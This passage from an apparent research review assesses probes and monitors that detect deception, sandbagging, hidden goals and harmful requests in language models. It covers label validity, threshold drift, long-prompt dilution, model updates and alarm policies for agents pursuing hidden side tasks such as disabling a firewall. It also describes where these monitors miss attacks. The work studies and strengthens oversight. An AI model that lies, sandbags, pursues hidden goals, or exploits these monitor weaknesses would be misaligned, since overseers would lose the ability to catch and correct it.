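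A simpler explanation, compatible with all three, is that the detectors learned the surface form of each setting. A detector trained on a model's denials that it could handle ASCII text transferred well to deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) at chess, which also involves apparent inability. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never detected sandbagging. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did.

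### Test models with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues tried to remove doubt about the labels by checking the beliefs of their 13 test models. They described a hidden behaviour in a system prompt, collected the model's responses and reasoning, and fine-tuned the model on these without the prompt. They then kept only responses whose reasoning showed a clear sign of the hidden belief.

A model trained on such reasoning might only be imitating it, so the team also looked for the belief in new situations. For the models trained to believe something about the user's gender, the new tasks included translations where the grammar depended on that gender. For the models that underperform at mathematics, the tasks were mathematics problems disguised in words, such as a hedge-fund interview puzzle.

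The gender models acted on their trained belief in 60% of cases when built on Qwen3.5-27B and 78% when built on Qwen3.6-27B. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming in 94% of cases. A model with a firm belief could still score below 100%, because it could answer many of the questions without using the belief. These results are much better evidence than most earlier test models offer. However, the other seven models, which have hidden behaviours such as inventing citations, had no such test.

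Verification is also circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only build test sets from lies that some method can expose, and the lies that nobody can verify may also be harder for probes to detect.

Cooney and colleagues ran a control experiment that helped to separate the effects of training from those of the behaviour itself. They gave an ordinary model the gender secret in its system prompt instead of training it in. A probe of the kind used by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, which is chance, and an AUROC of 0.68, so fine-tuning can't be the main reason it fails on this behaviour. The probe trained with a follow-up question scored 0.85 on the prompted version, compared with a median of 0.65 across the trained models.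 This suggests that fine-tuning caused the drop, but it could have done so either by making a real belief harder to read or by producing denials without the belief.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results on most of these hidden behaviours, but their probe had an AUROC of only 0.63 on the model that underperforms at mathematics. They argue that the label may be wrong, because the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when it denies having it. When they added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

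That experiment can't settle the question. With the example added, the conversation contains evidence that the denial is false, which makes the falsehood more contextual and less introspective. The team also removed the model's reasoning before reading its activations, so a belief that the model expressed only in its reasoning could have been present when it answered but missing when the team ran the probe on the transcript.

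Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested another model, which steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. The probe had an AUROC of 0.997 for false denials to enterprise customers and 0.75 for the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the persona for free users doesn't "believe" it has the goal. If a statement is a lie whenever the model believes the opposite in some context, the denials to free users are lies that the probe mostly missed. Cooney and colleagues' definition requires the model to know it is lying in the context where it lies, so by that definition the probe may have been right not to flag them. The probe's score can't be used to choose between these definitions, because any missed lie could then be explained away as a missing belief.

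### Telling a bad probe from a bad label

The first step is to relabel a random sample without looking at the probe's scores, and to report disagreement separately for positives and negatives. Cooney and colleagues did something similar for one part of Liars' Bench. That part labels a wrong answer to a dangerous question as a lie if the model answers correctly when the question is worded harmlessly. Their automated reviewer disagreed with 13% of the labels for honest answers and 34% of the labels for lies.

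If all of those disagreements were random label errors, even a perfect probe would have a measured AUROC of only about 0.77. The true effect is probably smaller, because the reviewer was checking the official answers, and a model that changes its answer under pressure may be contradicting its belief even when the official answer is wrong.

A reviewer can also disagree with a label because the labelling rule is too narrow. In one MASK example, church staff know about a rodent infestation, and the model admits this but invents reassuring details about where the rodents are. MASK checks only whether the model contradicts the statement that the staff know, so it labels the reply honest. Smith and colleagues found that a language model reading the whole transcript often judged that replies MASK had labelled honest contained lies. If a probe flagged the church reply, the result would count as a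 false positive even though the probe had detected a real falsehood.

Agreement between two language models doesn't establish that their labels are correct, because both may apply the same mistaken rule. Hopkins and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one human annotator on 65 examples, and the two agreed on 53. For misreported reasoning they agreed on 7 of 10 examples, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. The comparison did not include self-sycophancy, the category with the least stable labels.

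Scoring a probe separately on verified and doubtful cases helps show whether poor results come from the probe or the labels. A case is verified if independent reviewers agree on it and there is direct evidence of what the model believes, such as consistent answers to neutral questions. If the probe does badly on verified cases, the labels are unlikely to be the cause. If it does badly only on the doubtful cases, either their labels are wrong or they are harder. Researchers can find out which by gathering better evidence about the doubtful cases and rescoring them with the same probe.

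High scores need the same treatment, as the failed lies in Kumar's data showed. Papers should also report how many doubtful cases were removed, because a score on clear cases alone will usually be higher than a monitor could achieve on all the cases it has to judge.

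## Thresholds, input length and model updates

A probe can rank every example of a new task correctly and still misclassify half of them. Suppose a probe scores deceptive answers at +1 and honest ones at −1, and flags any answer that scores above 0. On a new task, it scores deceptive answers at +4 and honest ones at +2. Every deceptive answer still scores above every honest one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1.00, but the probe now flags all the honest answers too. If the scores had shifted down to −2 and −4 instead, the AUROC would still be 1.00, but the probe would flag nothing.

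Shifts like this arise easily in a linear probe. If a new format moves every activation by the same vector v, it moves every score by w · v. This shift can be large even when v has nothing to do with deception, because training on one format does nothing to keep w · v small.

### How a small shift multiplies false alarms

Suppose the scores of harmless cases follow a Gaussian distribution, and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so that 1% of them exceed it. If harmless scores rise by 0.45 standard deviations on new traffic, the false-positive rate triples to 3%. If they rise by one standard deviation, it reaches about 9%. Shire and Kim found that the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after a model update, which corresponds to a rise in scores of about 1.3 standard deviations.

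How much this matters depends on how rare the true cases are. The table extends the earlier example, in which 100 of a million transcripts are deceptive and the probe detects 95% of them.

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| 3% | 95 | 29,997 | 1 in 317 |
| 0.0095% | 95 | 95 | 1 in 2 |

If the false-positive rate triples and recall stays the same, reviewers have about 20,000 more false alarms to read and no more real ones. In practice, an upward shift in the probe's scores would also raise recall a little, but even with perfect recall, only 1 in 301 alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the probe could flag no more than about one in 10,500 harmless cases.

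### Thresholds in new domains

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) is about detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-positive rate on different harmless data. The paper warns that the curated prompts developers use to set thresholds can differ substantially from what real users type.

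*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tests how well a compliance detector transfers between 20 domains, using a model with 1 billion parameters. For each domain, it fits a direction and sets a threshold that flags 5% of negatives, then applies both to the other 19. Mean AUROC barely changes, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. The median false-positive rate rises only to 7%, but in the worst 5% of pairings the rate is at least 26%. Because most thresholds transfer tolerably, a developer who tested only one or two new domains could easily miss the bad pairings.

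Turning scores into probabilities doesn't remove the problem. In the same experiment, the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency grew from 0.023 within a domain to 0.156 across domains.

A new threshold helps only if the probe still reliably scores positive examples above negative ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports five probes with AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test but 0.701 to 0.860 on closely matched pairs. Choosing a new threshold from labelled pairs still left an error of 0.229 to 0.329, because the two groups' scores overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them.

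When true cases are rare, a developer can correct a simple shift in scores without labels by collecting new traffic and setting the threshold so that 1% of it is flagged. If one input in 10,000 is a true case, a million inputs contain 100 true cases. The threshold flags 10,000 inputs, of which at least 9,900 are false positives, so the false-positive rate is between 0.99% and 1%. This controls the number of false alarms but not recall. A probe that scored harmless inputs above true cases would also flag 1% of the traffic, nearly all of it harmless. The task also no longer counts as unseen, because the developer used its data to set the threshold.

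### Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests

Input length can cause a much larger shift than a change of domain. Kramár and colleagues tested this with probes that use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations on a user's prompt to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They excluded several kinds of data from training and even more from validation, where they set the threshold.

| Data | Training | Validation | Test |
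|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | | | |
| Short ordinary prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| Short questions about security | yes | no | yes |
| Multi-turn conversations about security | yes | no | yes |
| Long coding prompts | no | no | yes |
| **Attacks** | | | |
| Short requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Multi-turn requests | yes | no | yes |
| Requests inside long prompts | no | no | yes |
| Disguised requests | no | no | yes |

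Even where a type of data appears in all three columns, the splits differ. For example, the ordinary prompts for validation were unrelated to coding, while those for testing were all about coding. The long harmless prompts, padded with code repositories, averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

For each design, the team trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on the validation data. They chose the threshold that minimised the same error. According to the paper, a false alarm has a weight of 50 on ordinary traffic and 2 on a harmless security question, and a missed attack has a weight of 5. Because the validation data contained only short prompts, this procedure could not adjust the threshold for length.

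These are the main results for six probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to classify the same requests:

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 8.63% |
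| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% | 30.50% | 5.35% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 2.04% |

The linear averaging probe and the attention probe look adequate on short attacks but miss most of the long ones. The rolling-window probe, which the team selected for further experiments, misses about as few short attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash and half as many long ones as Gemini does. It does much worse on multi-turn attacks, and the training data contained only 41 of them.

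The published overall errors need some caution because they can be reproduced from the individual rates only if a missed attack has a weight of 2, not the stated 5. With a weight of 5, the overall error would be about 12.3% for the averaging probe and 8.5% for the linear probe with running averages, which reverses their published order. The selected probe would still have a lower error than both, at about 4.2%.

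Some of the test sets are also small. Every published false-positive rate on harmless multi-turn conversations is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that the set contained only 61 conversations. A difference of three percentage points would then represent two conversations.

### Why averaging misses long attacks and a maximum raises false alarms

An attack request of 50 tokens might score +4 on each token, while the ordinary tokens around it score −1 each. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (50 × 4 − 50 × 1) / 100 = 1.5, which is above a threshold of 0. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same request gives an average of −0.9997, while a harmless prompt of that length averages −1. This difference of 0.0003 is likely to be far smaller than the ordinary variation between code repositories. Averaging over a long prompt therefore moves the attack's score below the threshold and also makes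 it much harder to rank attacks above harmless prompts.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns to give relevant tokens more weight. But the weights have to add up to 1, so thousands of ordinary tokens can still outweigh a few suspicious ones. Suppose each attack token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. The 50 attack tokens then have 99.9% of the weight in the short prompt but about 5% in the long one, and the score falls from about 4 to −0.7.

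The attention probe in the study flagged none of the long harmless prompts, so its threshold could have been lower for long inputs. Error rates at a single threshold don't show how many of the missed attacks a lower one would have caught.

Taking the highest token score avoids dilution, because adding ordinary tokens can't lower a maximum. But every extra token gives a harmless prompt another chance to exceed the threshold. If each harmless token does so with probability p, independently of the others, a prompt of n tokens causes a false alarm with probability

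1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each token in an ordinary prompt independently has a 0.000001 probability of triggering the probe, the probability that at least one does is 0.01% for a prompt of 100 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real increase will usually be smaller, but the study also found that long ordinary prompts were flagged more often than short ones. The MultiMax probe, which computes several learned scores for every token, takes the maximum of each score over the prompt and adds up the maxima, flagged 0.3% of the short prompts and 7.76% of the long ones. A version with 20 learned scores flagged 82.14% of the long ones.

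The rolling-window probe is a compromise. It builds on a design by McKenzie and colleagues, which averages the token scores s₁, s₂, … within every window of T neighbouring tokens and then takes the highest average:

score = maxᵢ (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁ + … + sᵢ₊ₜ₋₁) / T, where t = T

In a 10-token window, one stray token at +4 among neighbours at −1 gives an average of −0.5, which raises no alarm. Ten attack tokens in a row, each at +4, give an average of 4, however long the rest of the prompt is. The Gemini version uses attention weights within each 10-token window instead of a plain average.

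The linear probe with running averages, a design by Cunningham and colleagues, smooths the scores much less. Each new token's score makes up half of the running average, and the probe uses the highest value the average reaches. The same stray token would lift the average from −1 to 1.5 and trigger an alarm. This may be why the probe caught nearly all long attacks but flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts and 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

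Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The rolling-window probe did almost as well without any long prompts in its training or validation data. But its designers knew that long prompts were the problem, so its success is weaker evidence that probes can handle input changes nobody anticipated.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The best one missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts. The search used some long prompts to score candidates, so long prompts were not a completely new type of data for this probe.

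Deliberate evasion is a further difficulty, and neither the probes nor the language models in the study resisted it reliably.

### The cascade

A cascade, in which a language model checks the probe's doubtful cases, needs two thresholds. The system passes a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. The language model makes the final decision on prompts that score in between.

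To find good thresholds, the team started with a cascade that sends every prompt to the language model. They then let the probe classify the prompts with the highest or lowest probe scores, at each step choosing the end where this added the least error per call saved. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the best cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The share of prompts this cascade sent to Flash is given as 8% in the main text but about 3% in an appendix.

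Combining the selected probe with Flash can work better than using either alone because they make different mistakes. The probe missed fewer long attacks than Flash, while Flash missed about half as many multi-turn attacks as the probe. But the team drew the cost curve by trying thresholds on the test data, which probably makes the best point look slightly better than it is, and the error bars overlap at most points.

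A cascade also helps with rare cases. Suppose the probe sends 8% of a million prompts, including all 100 true cases, to a language model that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. About 800 false alarms remain, so roughly one alarm in nine is real, compared with 1 in 106 for the probe alone. The actual share of real alarms would probably be lower, because harmless prompts that the probe wrongly flags may also be harder for the language model to classify.

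A cascade can't correct a confident mistake by the probe. If long prompts push an attack's score below the lower threshold, the attack never reaches the language model. If scores shift upward instead, more harmless prompts fall between the thresholds, which adds language model calls, or above the upper one, where the system flags them without a second check.

### When the monitored model changes

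An update to the monitored model can also make a probe unreliable. Duan tested frozen probes after 12 updates to two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, although some updates were available only for Qwen. The probes mostly kept working after quantisation but often did worse after fine-tuning. Five of the updates were forms of quantisation. Another six used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of weights added to the model. These six covered three datasets, each with the added weights either kept separate or merged into the model. The last update, QLoRA, applied the same kind of fine-tuning to a quantised model.

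The study contains 2,520 cases, each a combination of model, property, update, layer and random training sample. Quantisation never lowered a probe's AUROC below 0.70, whereas each of the three kinds of fine-tuning did so in 13.75% of cases. The results were almost the same whether the added weights were kept separate or merged, so the change in the weights caused the drops, not the way the model was run.

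The losses varied widely between the four properties:

| Property | Original median AUROC | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Cases losing at least 0.05 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
| High-stakes requests | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
| Unsafe requests versus safe lookalikes | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

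A small loss of AUROC can accompany a large loss of recall. After model updates, the probes for high-stakes requests lost a median of 0.014 AUROC but 11.7 percentage points of recall at a 1% false-positive rate. These medians include the nearly harmless quantisation updates, so the typical loss after fine-tuning is probably larger. These recall figures assume that the developer resets the threshold after each update, so a monitor that keeps its old threshold could do worse.

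Most of these probes read the end of the prompt. In a smaller comparison of 12 cases, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the model's response and by 0.030 for those that read the prompt. If that difference holds more widely, model updates may be a greater risk for deception probes, which usually read responses.

Updates mostly preserved the information the probes needed. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cases, and these probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Fine-tuning had evidently moved the relevant direction without destroying it.

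This suggested a repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a linear map A that approximates each prompt's old activation from its new one. The original probe is then applied to Ax instead of the new activation x. In a test of 216 cases, 105 needed no repair and this method repaired the other 111. It failed when Duan shuffled the pairs or used a random rotation as the map, so the map has to be fitted to correctly paired activations.

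A case counted as repaired if the probe regained at least half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, which is a lenient standard. The results for personal data far exceeded it, with AUROCs of 0.853 to 0.861 after repair, compared with 0.855 originally. But AUROC measures only ranking, so a developer would still have to check the threshold. The method also can't fix a probe that fails on a new task, because two different tasks don't provide pairs of activations for the same prompt.

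In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) try to design probes that are less sensitive to model updates. They choose a few hundred reference examples, called anchors, and describe each new example by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors. The probe uses only these angles. After an update, the developer runs the anchors through the new model and measures the angles again. If the update only rotated all the activations together, the angles and the probe's scores would not change.

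Real updates change activations in more ways than rotation, but these probes still held up better than standard ones when Bakker and Louizos quantised and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models. The same method can move a probe to an entirely different model. Moving probes for unsafe responses this way lowered their AUROC from 0.949 to 0.864 on one dataset and from 0.875 to 0.836 on another.

Probes transferred less reliably to other model families. A probe that predicts whether a model will solve a mathematics problem scored only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Probes trained on that model reached about 0.785, so the information was present but the transferred probe did not detect it. Bakker and Louizos also found that recall at a 10% false-positive rate fell more than the AUROCs suggested.

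### Alarm policies for agents

AI agents add another complication, because a single task can involve many model calls and give the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that developers should measure false alarms per task, since a person reviews or interrupts a whole task. If each step of a harmless task has a 5% chance of causing a false alarm, and the steps are independent, the formula for long prompts gives these rates:

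| Steps in the task | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

If the steps in a task always trigger alarms together, the alarm rate per task stays at 5%. If no two steps ever do, it can reach 5% times the number of steps, up to 100%. The rate per step therefore doesn't determine the rate per task, even with more data on individual steps.

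Gao sets the threshold using the highest score from each harmless task in a set, so that each task counts once. The strictest threshold is the highest of these scores. If more than 5% of harmless tasks would exceed a threshold, the chance that m independent harmless tasks all stay below it is less than 0.95ᵐ, which drops under 5% when m reaches 59. A developer therefore needs at least 59 harmless tasks to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is no more than 5%.

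By the same reasoning, a 10% limit requires 29 tasks and a 1% limit requires 299. A developer would need about 31,500 tasks to certify the 0.0095% rate from the base-rate example. The guarantee holds only if future tasks come from the same distribution as the tasks used to set the threshold.

Gao applied this rule to four benchmarks. The limits in the table are the false-positive rates that the thresholds were meant to respect.

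| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Recall, 5% limit | Recall, 10% limit | Actual false-positive rate, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests (probe and text features) | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Refusals (probe and text features) | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9.1% |
| Agent obeys planted instructions (probe) | 0.803 | 5% | 53% | 18.7% |
| Browser agent fails its task (probe) | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

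In the benchmark with planted instructions, an attacker hides commands in the results of an agent's tools. The agent attempted each case ten times, and a case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any safe attempt. The threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases produced them in 14 of 75, or 18.7%. A rate that high would have had about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. Because the threshold stayed fixed, the distribution of scores had evidently changed between calibration and test, even though the agent and benchmark were the same and only the user tasks were new.

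Another probe on this benchmark averaged activations over the whole request. It ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% limit it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. For the browser agent, Gao had only 23 independent harmless task templates for calibration. These were too few to certify a threshold even at the 10% limit, so the rule did not set one.

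These results don't show how often alarm policies fail in general. The benchmark with planted instructions had 38 unsafe cases, two fewer than Gao had required in advance, and the results changed considerably with the number of attempts per case. A system that tries each task once would need its own threshold and test.

Choosing the probe with the highest AUROC can also be a mistake. In an exploratory experiment on predicting refusals, Gao trained a monitor to rank well at false-positive rates below 10% instead of over the full range. This lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it raised recall from 78% to 81% and cut the actual false-positive rate from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao had seen the test results before trying this, and a similar attempt for the 5% limit lowered recall from 72% to 57%.

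## Training methods that widen a probe's range

To change the direction a probe has learned, a developer has to train it on different data or limit which parts of the activations it can use. Resetting the probe's threshold or changing how it pools token scores leaves the direction the same. In the earlier two-feature example, the probe relied on a format cue because the cue matched the label in every training transcript. If half the deceptive and half the honest transcripts had contained the cue, it would not have helped predict the labels, and the probe would have learned to use the deception feature instead.

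More varied training data stops a probe from relying on a shortcut only if the feature behind the shortcut varies too. If every deceptive example still comes from an instruction to lie, the probe can learn to detect the instruction instead of the deception.

### Varied writing styles

In Kumar's test with eight writing styles, probes trained only on plain answers had mean AUROCs of 0.652, 0.759, 0.609 and 0.485 on four Gemma models, ordered from smallest to largest. Kumar then added pirate, formal, robotic and poetic answers to the probes' training data for two of the models and tested the new probes on the other four styles. Their mean AUROC was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest.

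Comparing 0.485 with 0.983 greatly overstates the effect of the added styles, because the two probes read different layers. These are the largest model's AUROCs on the four styles that were absent from all the training data:

| Style | Plain training, layer 27 | Plain training, layer 34 | Plain and four styles, layer 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
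| Slang | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Mean | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

The mean rises by 0.436 between the first two columns and by only 0.062 when the training data include other styles. The change of layer may not fully explain the first rise, because the plain probe's score on childlike answers for the 4-billion-parameter model also rises between the two experiments, from 0.675 to 0.998, and Kumar mentions no change of layer for that model.

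Kumar concludes that larger models looked less robust only because the training data were too narrow. Based on the table, the choice of layer appears to have mattered more. Kumar could not have used plain answers to find the better layer, because probes scored almost perfectly on them at most layers. Kumar chose layer 34 during the experiment with added styles, so the styled answers may have been more useful for choosing the layer than for fitting the weights.

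All the styled answers still came from the same contrast between honest and deceptive system prompts. Kumar acknowledges that the new probes may have learned a more robust way to recognise the deceptive prompt. The experiment didn't test the new probes on role play or belief contradictions, so it shows transfer across styles but not across kinds of deception.

### A large and varied set of falsehoods

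Hollinsworth and colleagues varied the task as well as the style. Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, each with its own topic or format:

- **Follow-up questions** (19 families, 76% of transcripts). These take conversations from existing datasets and add a question about the assistant's answer, with a true or false reply.
- **Models' own lies** (5 families, 18%). Models lie in deception games, under instructions or pressure, or after a long conversation in which the assistant has behaved disreputably.
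- **Special cases** (4 families, 6%). These include misreported tool results, very long conversations and plain false statements.

In the largest group, the same follow-up question can produce four kinds of transcript:

| First answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Honest |
| True | No | Falsehood |
| False | Yes | Falsehood |
| False | No | Honest |

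If the four kinds are equally common, the truth of the first answer, the word "Yes" and a weighted sum of the two all fail to predict the label. A linear probe can therefore succeed only if the model has already computed whether the reply fits the conversation, or if some other shortcut remains.

The team balanced the labels, controlled for length and number of messages, and capped each family at 8,000 transcripts. Based on a review by Claude Fable 5, they estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain reasoning, and most of the situations are simple or artificial.

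They trained four types of probe, all of which read six layers between 30% and 90% of the way through the model. The parameter counts and AUROCs below are for Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba.

| Probe | How it works | Parameters | AUROC on FIBS validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | Averages six linear probes, one per layer, at the last token | 24,582 | 0.925 |
| MLPEnsemble | Averages six small neural networks, one per layer, at the last token | 6.3 million | 0.956 |
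| EFC | Uses the average activation over the last question and reply, and how activation entries vary together | 3.2 million | 0.997 |
| Axial | Runs a small transformer over the same tokens and all six layers | 7.3 million | 0.998 |

The first two AUROCs are averages for the single-layer probes, so the full ensembles may do somewhat better.

### How the FIBS probes did on AI agents

The main tests use two benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, in which an AI agent uses tools to complete a task for a user. In some runs, the system prompt also gives the agent a hidden side task, such as disabling a firewall. Steps count as positives from the agent's first action on the side task onwards. Earlier steps, and all steps in honest runs, count as negatives.

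After each step, Hollinsworth and colleagues added a question about the agent's conduct and ran the probe on two possible replies, "No" and "Yes". If the agent has worked on the side task, "No" is a lie. The final score is the probe's score for "No" minus its score for "Yes", which cancels anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally.

The best AUROCs were 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena. The strongest language-model monitors, which read the agent's actions but not its reasoning or system prompt, scored 0.977 and 0.976.

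The probes were probably detecting more than the instruction to pursue a side task. On SHADE-Arena, about 35% of the negatives for Qwen3.5-397B are steps from runs with a side task, taken before the agent began it. A perfect detector of the instruction would rank every positive above the other 65% of negatives but do no better than chance against this 35%, so its AUROC would be about 0.83. But a detector that also favoured later steps could score higher, because the positives come later in each run.

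Scores rose with the amount of training data. The team trained probes on between 3,000 and 152,980 transcripts, with equal numbers from each of the 28 families. Going from 39,000 transcripts to the full set raised AUROC on SHADE-Arena for all four probe types on each of three models, and the uncertainty interval excluded zero for nine of the twelve gains. Ten of the gains were 0.01 or less, but small gains matter near the top of the scale, where a rise from 0.980 to 0.987 reduces the share of wrongly ranked pairs by about a third.

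More complex probes were not reliably better. These are the shares of positive steps that each probe caught on SHADE-Arena at a 1% false-positive rate, for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3:

| Probe | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | 45.6% | 16.4% |
| MLPEnsemble | 39.2% | 30.5% |
| EFC | 29.1% | 64.5% |
| Axial | 29.9% | 61.2% |

The simplest probe performed best on one model and worst on the other. The axial and EFC probes scored highest on FIBS validation data for both models, so a developer who relied on those scores would have chosen the wrong probe for Nemotron-3 Ultra.

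These recall figures are also optimistic, because Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold using the negatives from the test itself. This guarantees a false-positive rate of 1%, which a threshold chosen on other data might not achieve. Honest SHADE-Arena runs of Qwen3.5-397B average about 31 steps, so even at 1% per step, about 27% of honest runs would trigger at least one false alarm if false alarms were independent.

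The follow-up question also differed between the benchmarks. On SHADE-Arena it was "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" This question caused false positives in long runs on BashArena, so the team instead asked "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" The more specific question raised every probe's AUROC on Qwen3.5-397B by 0.03 to 0.06. Without it, the best probe on that model would probably have scored at most about 0.95, below the best language-model monitor. A developer who didn't know what kind of misconduct to ask about might get the lower score. BashArena is also not strictly an unseen task, because its results influenced the choice of question.

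### How the FIBS probes did on hidden beliefs

In the agent tests, the transcript contains the evidence that a denial is false. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on falsehoods that depend on what the model believes. One test used 90 politically sensitive questions that models developed in China sometimes answer falsely without being told to lie. All four probe types had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

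This is good evidence of transfer beyond instructed lies, but the test was easier than monitoring real answers would be. It included only answers that another model had rated as almost certainly truthful or almost certainly deceptive. The truthful and deceptive answers also differed in content, so the probes may have relied partly on their wording.

On eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, the probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the model that underperforms at mathematics. For the free-tier persona of the model that promotes a cloud provider, the probe caught 2% of the denials at a 2% false-positive rate, which is no better than flagging at random. It is unclear whether the models were really lying in either of these last two cases (see the section on labels).

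Asking the model whether it had answered truthfully worked about as well as using a probe. The team compared the probabilities of an admission and a denial. This method needs no training data and had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe. On the agent benchmarks, however, the best probe for each of the three largest models caught more positive steps than this method at a 1% false-positive rate.

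### Specialised probes

Another approach is to train a separate probe for each kind of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model a factual statement to repeat under either an honest or a dishonest system prompt, and trained the probe to classify which prompt the model had received. They excluded the last five tokens so that the probe would not have access to the end of the statement.

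The researchers wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets:

| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive prompts | 0.689 |
| One probe chosen for all ten datasets | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 specialised probes for each dataset | 0.797 |

The single probe scored 0.032 higher than the standard one, and choosing a specialised probe for each dataset raised the gain to 0.108. But the team chose the specialised probes after seeing the test results, which would raise the average even if all 16 probes were equally good and their scores differed only by chance.

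Chance can't explain the whole gain. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half in 45% of trials, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. The gain varied greatly between datasets. AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697 on one set of lies under pressure, but only from 0.984 to 0.985 on another dataset.

A fairer test is to choose each probe by the name of the deception it targets. The team generated a dataset for each of the 16 kinds, and the matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of them. It ranked among the top three of the 16 probes on 8 datasets, compared with about 3 expected by chance. These examples also came from prompts telling the model how to behave, so matching may work less well when the model deceives without such instructions.

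The conference listing for *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* is just the paper's abstract, so it adds no independent evidence. The 20% average improvement in its plain-language summary is the after-the-fact gain, expressed relative to the standard probe.

The team also trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, layers, factual statements and token choices. The prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC. The team takes this as evidence that probes detect an intention to deceive. But the prompt was the only difference between the positive and negative training examples, so its wording would also matter a lot if the probes detected only a trace of the instruction.

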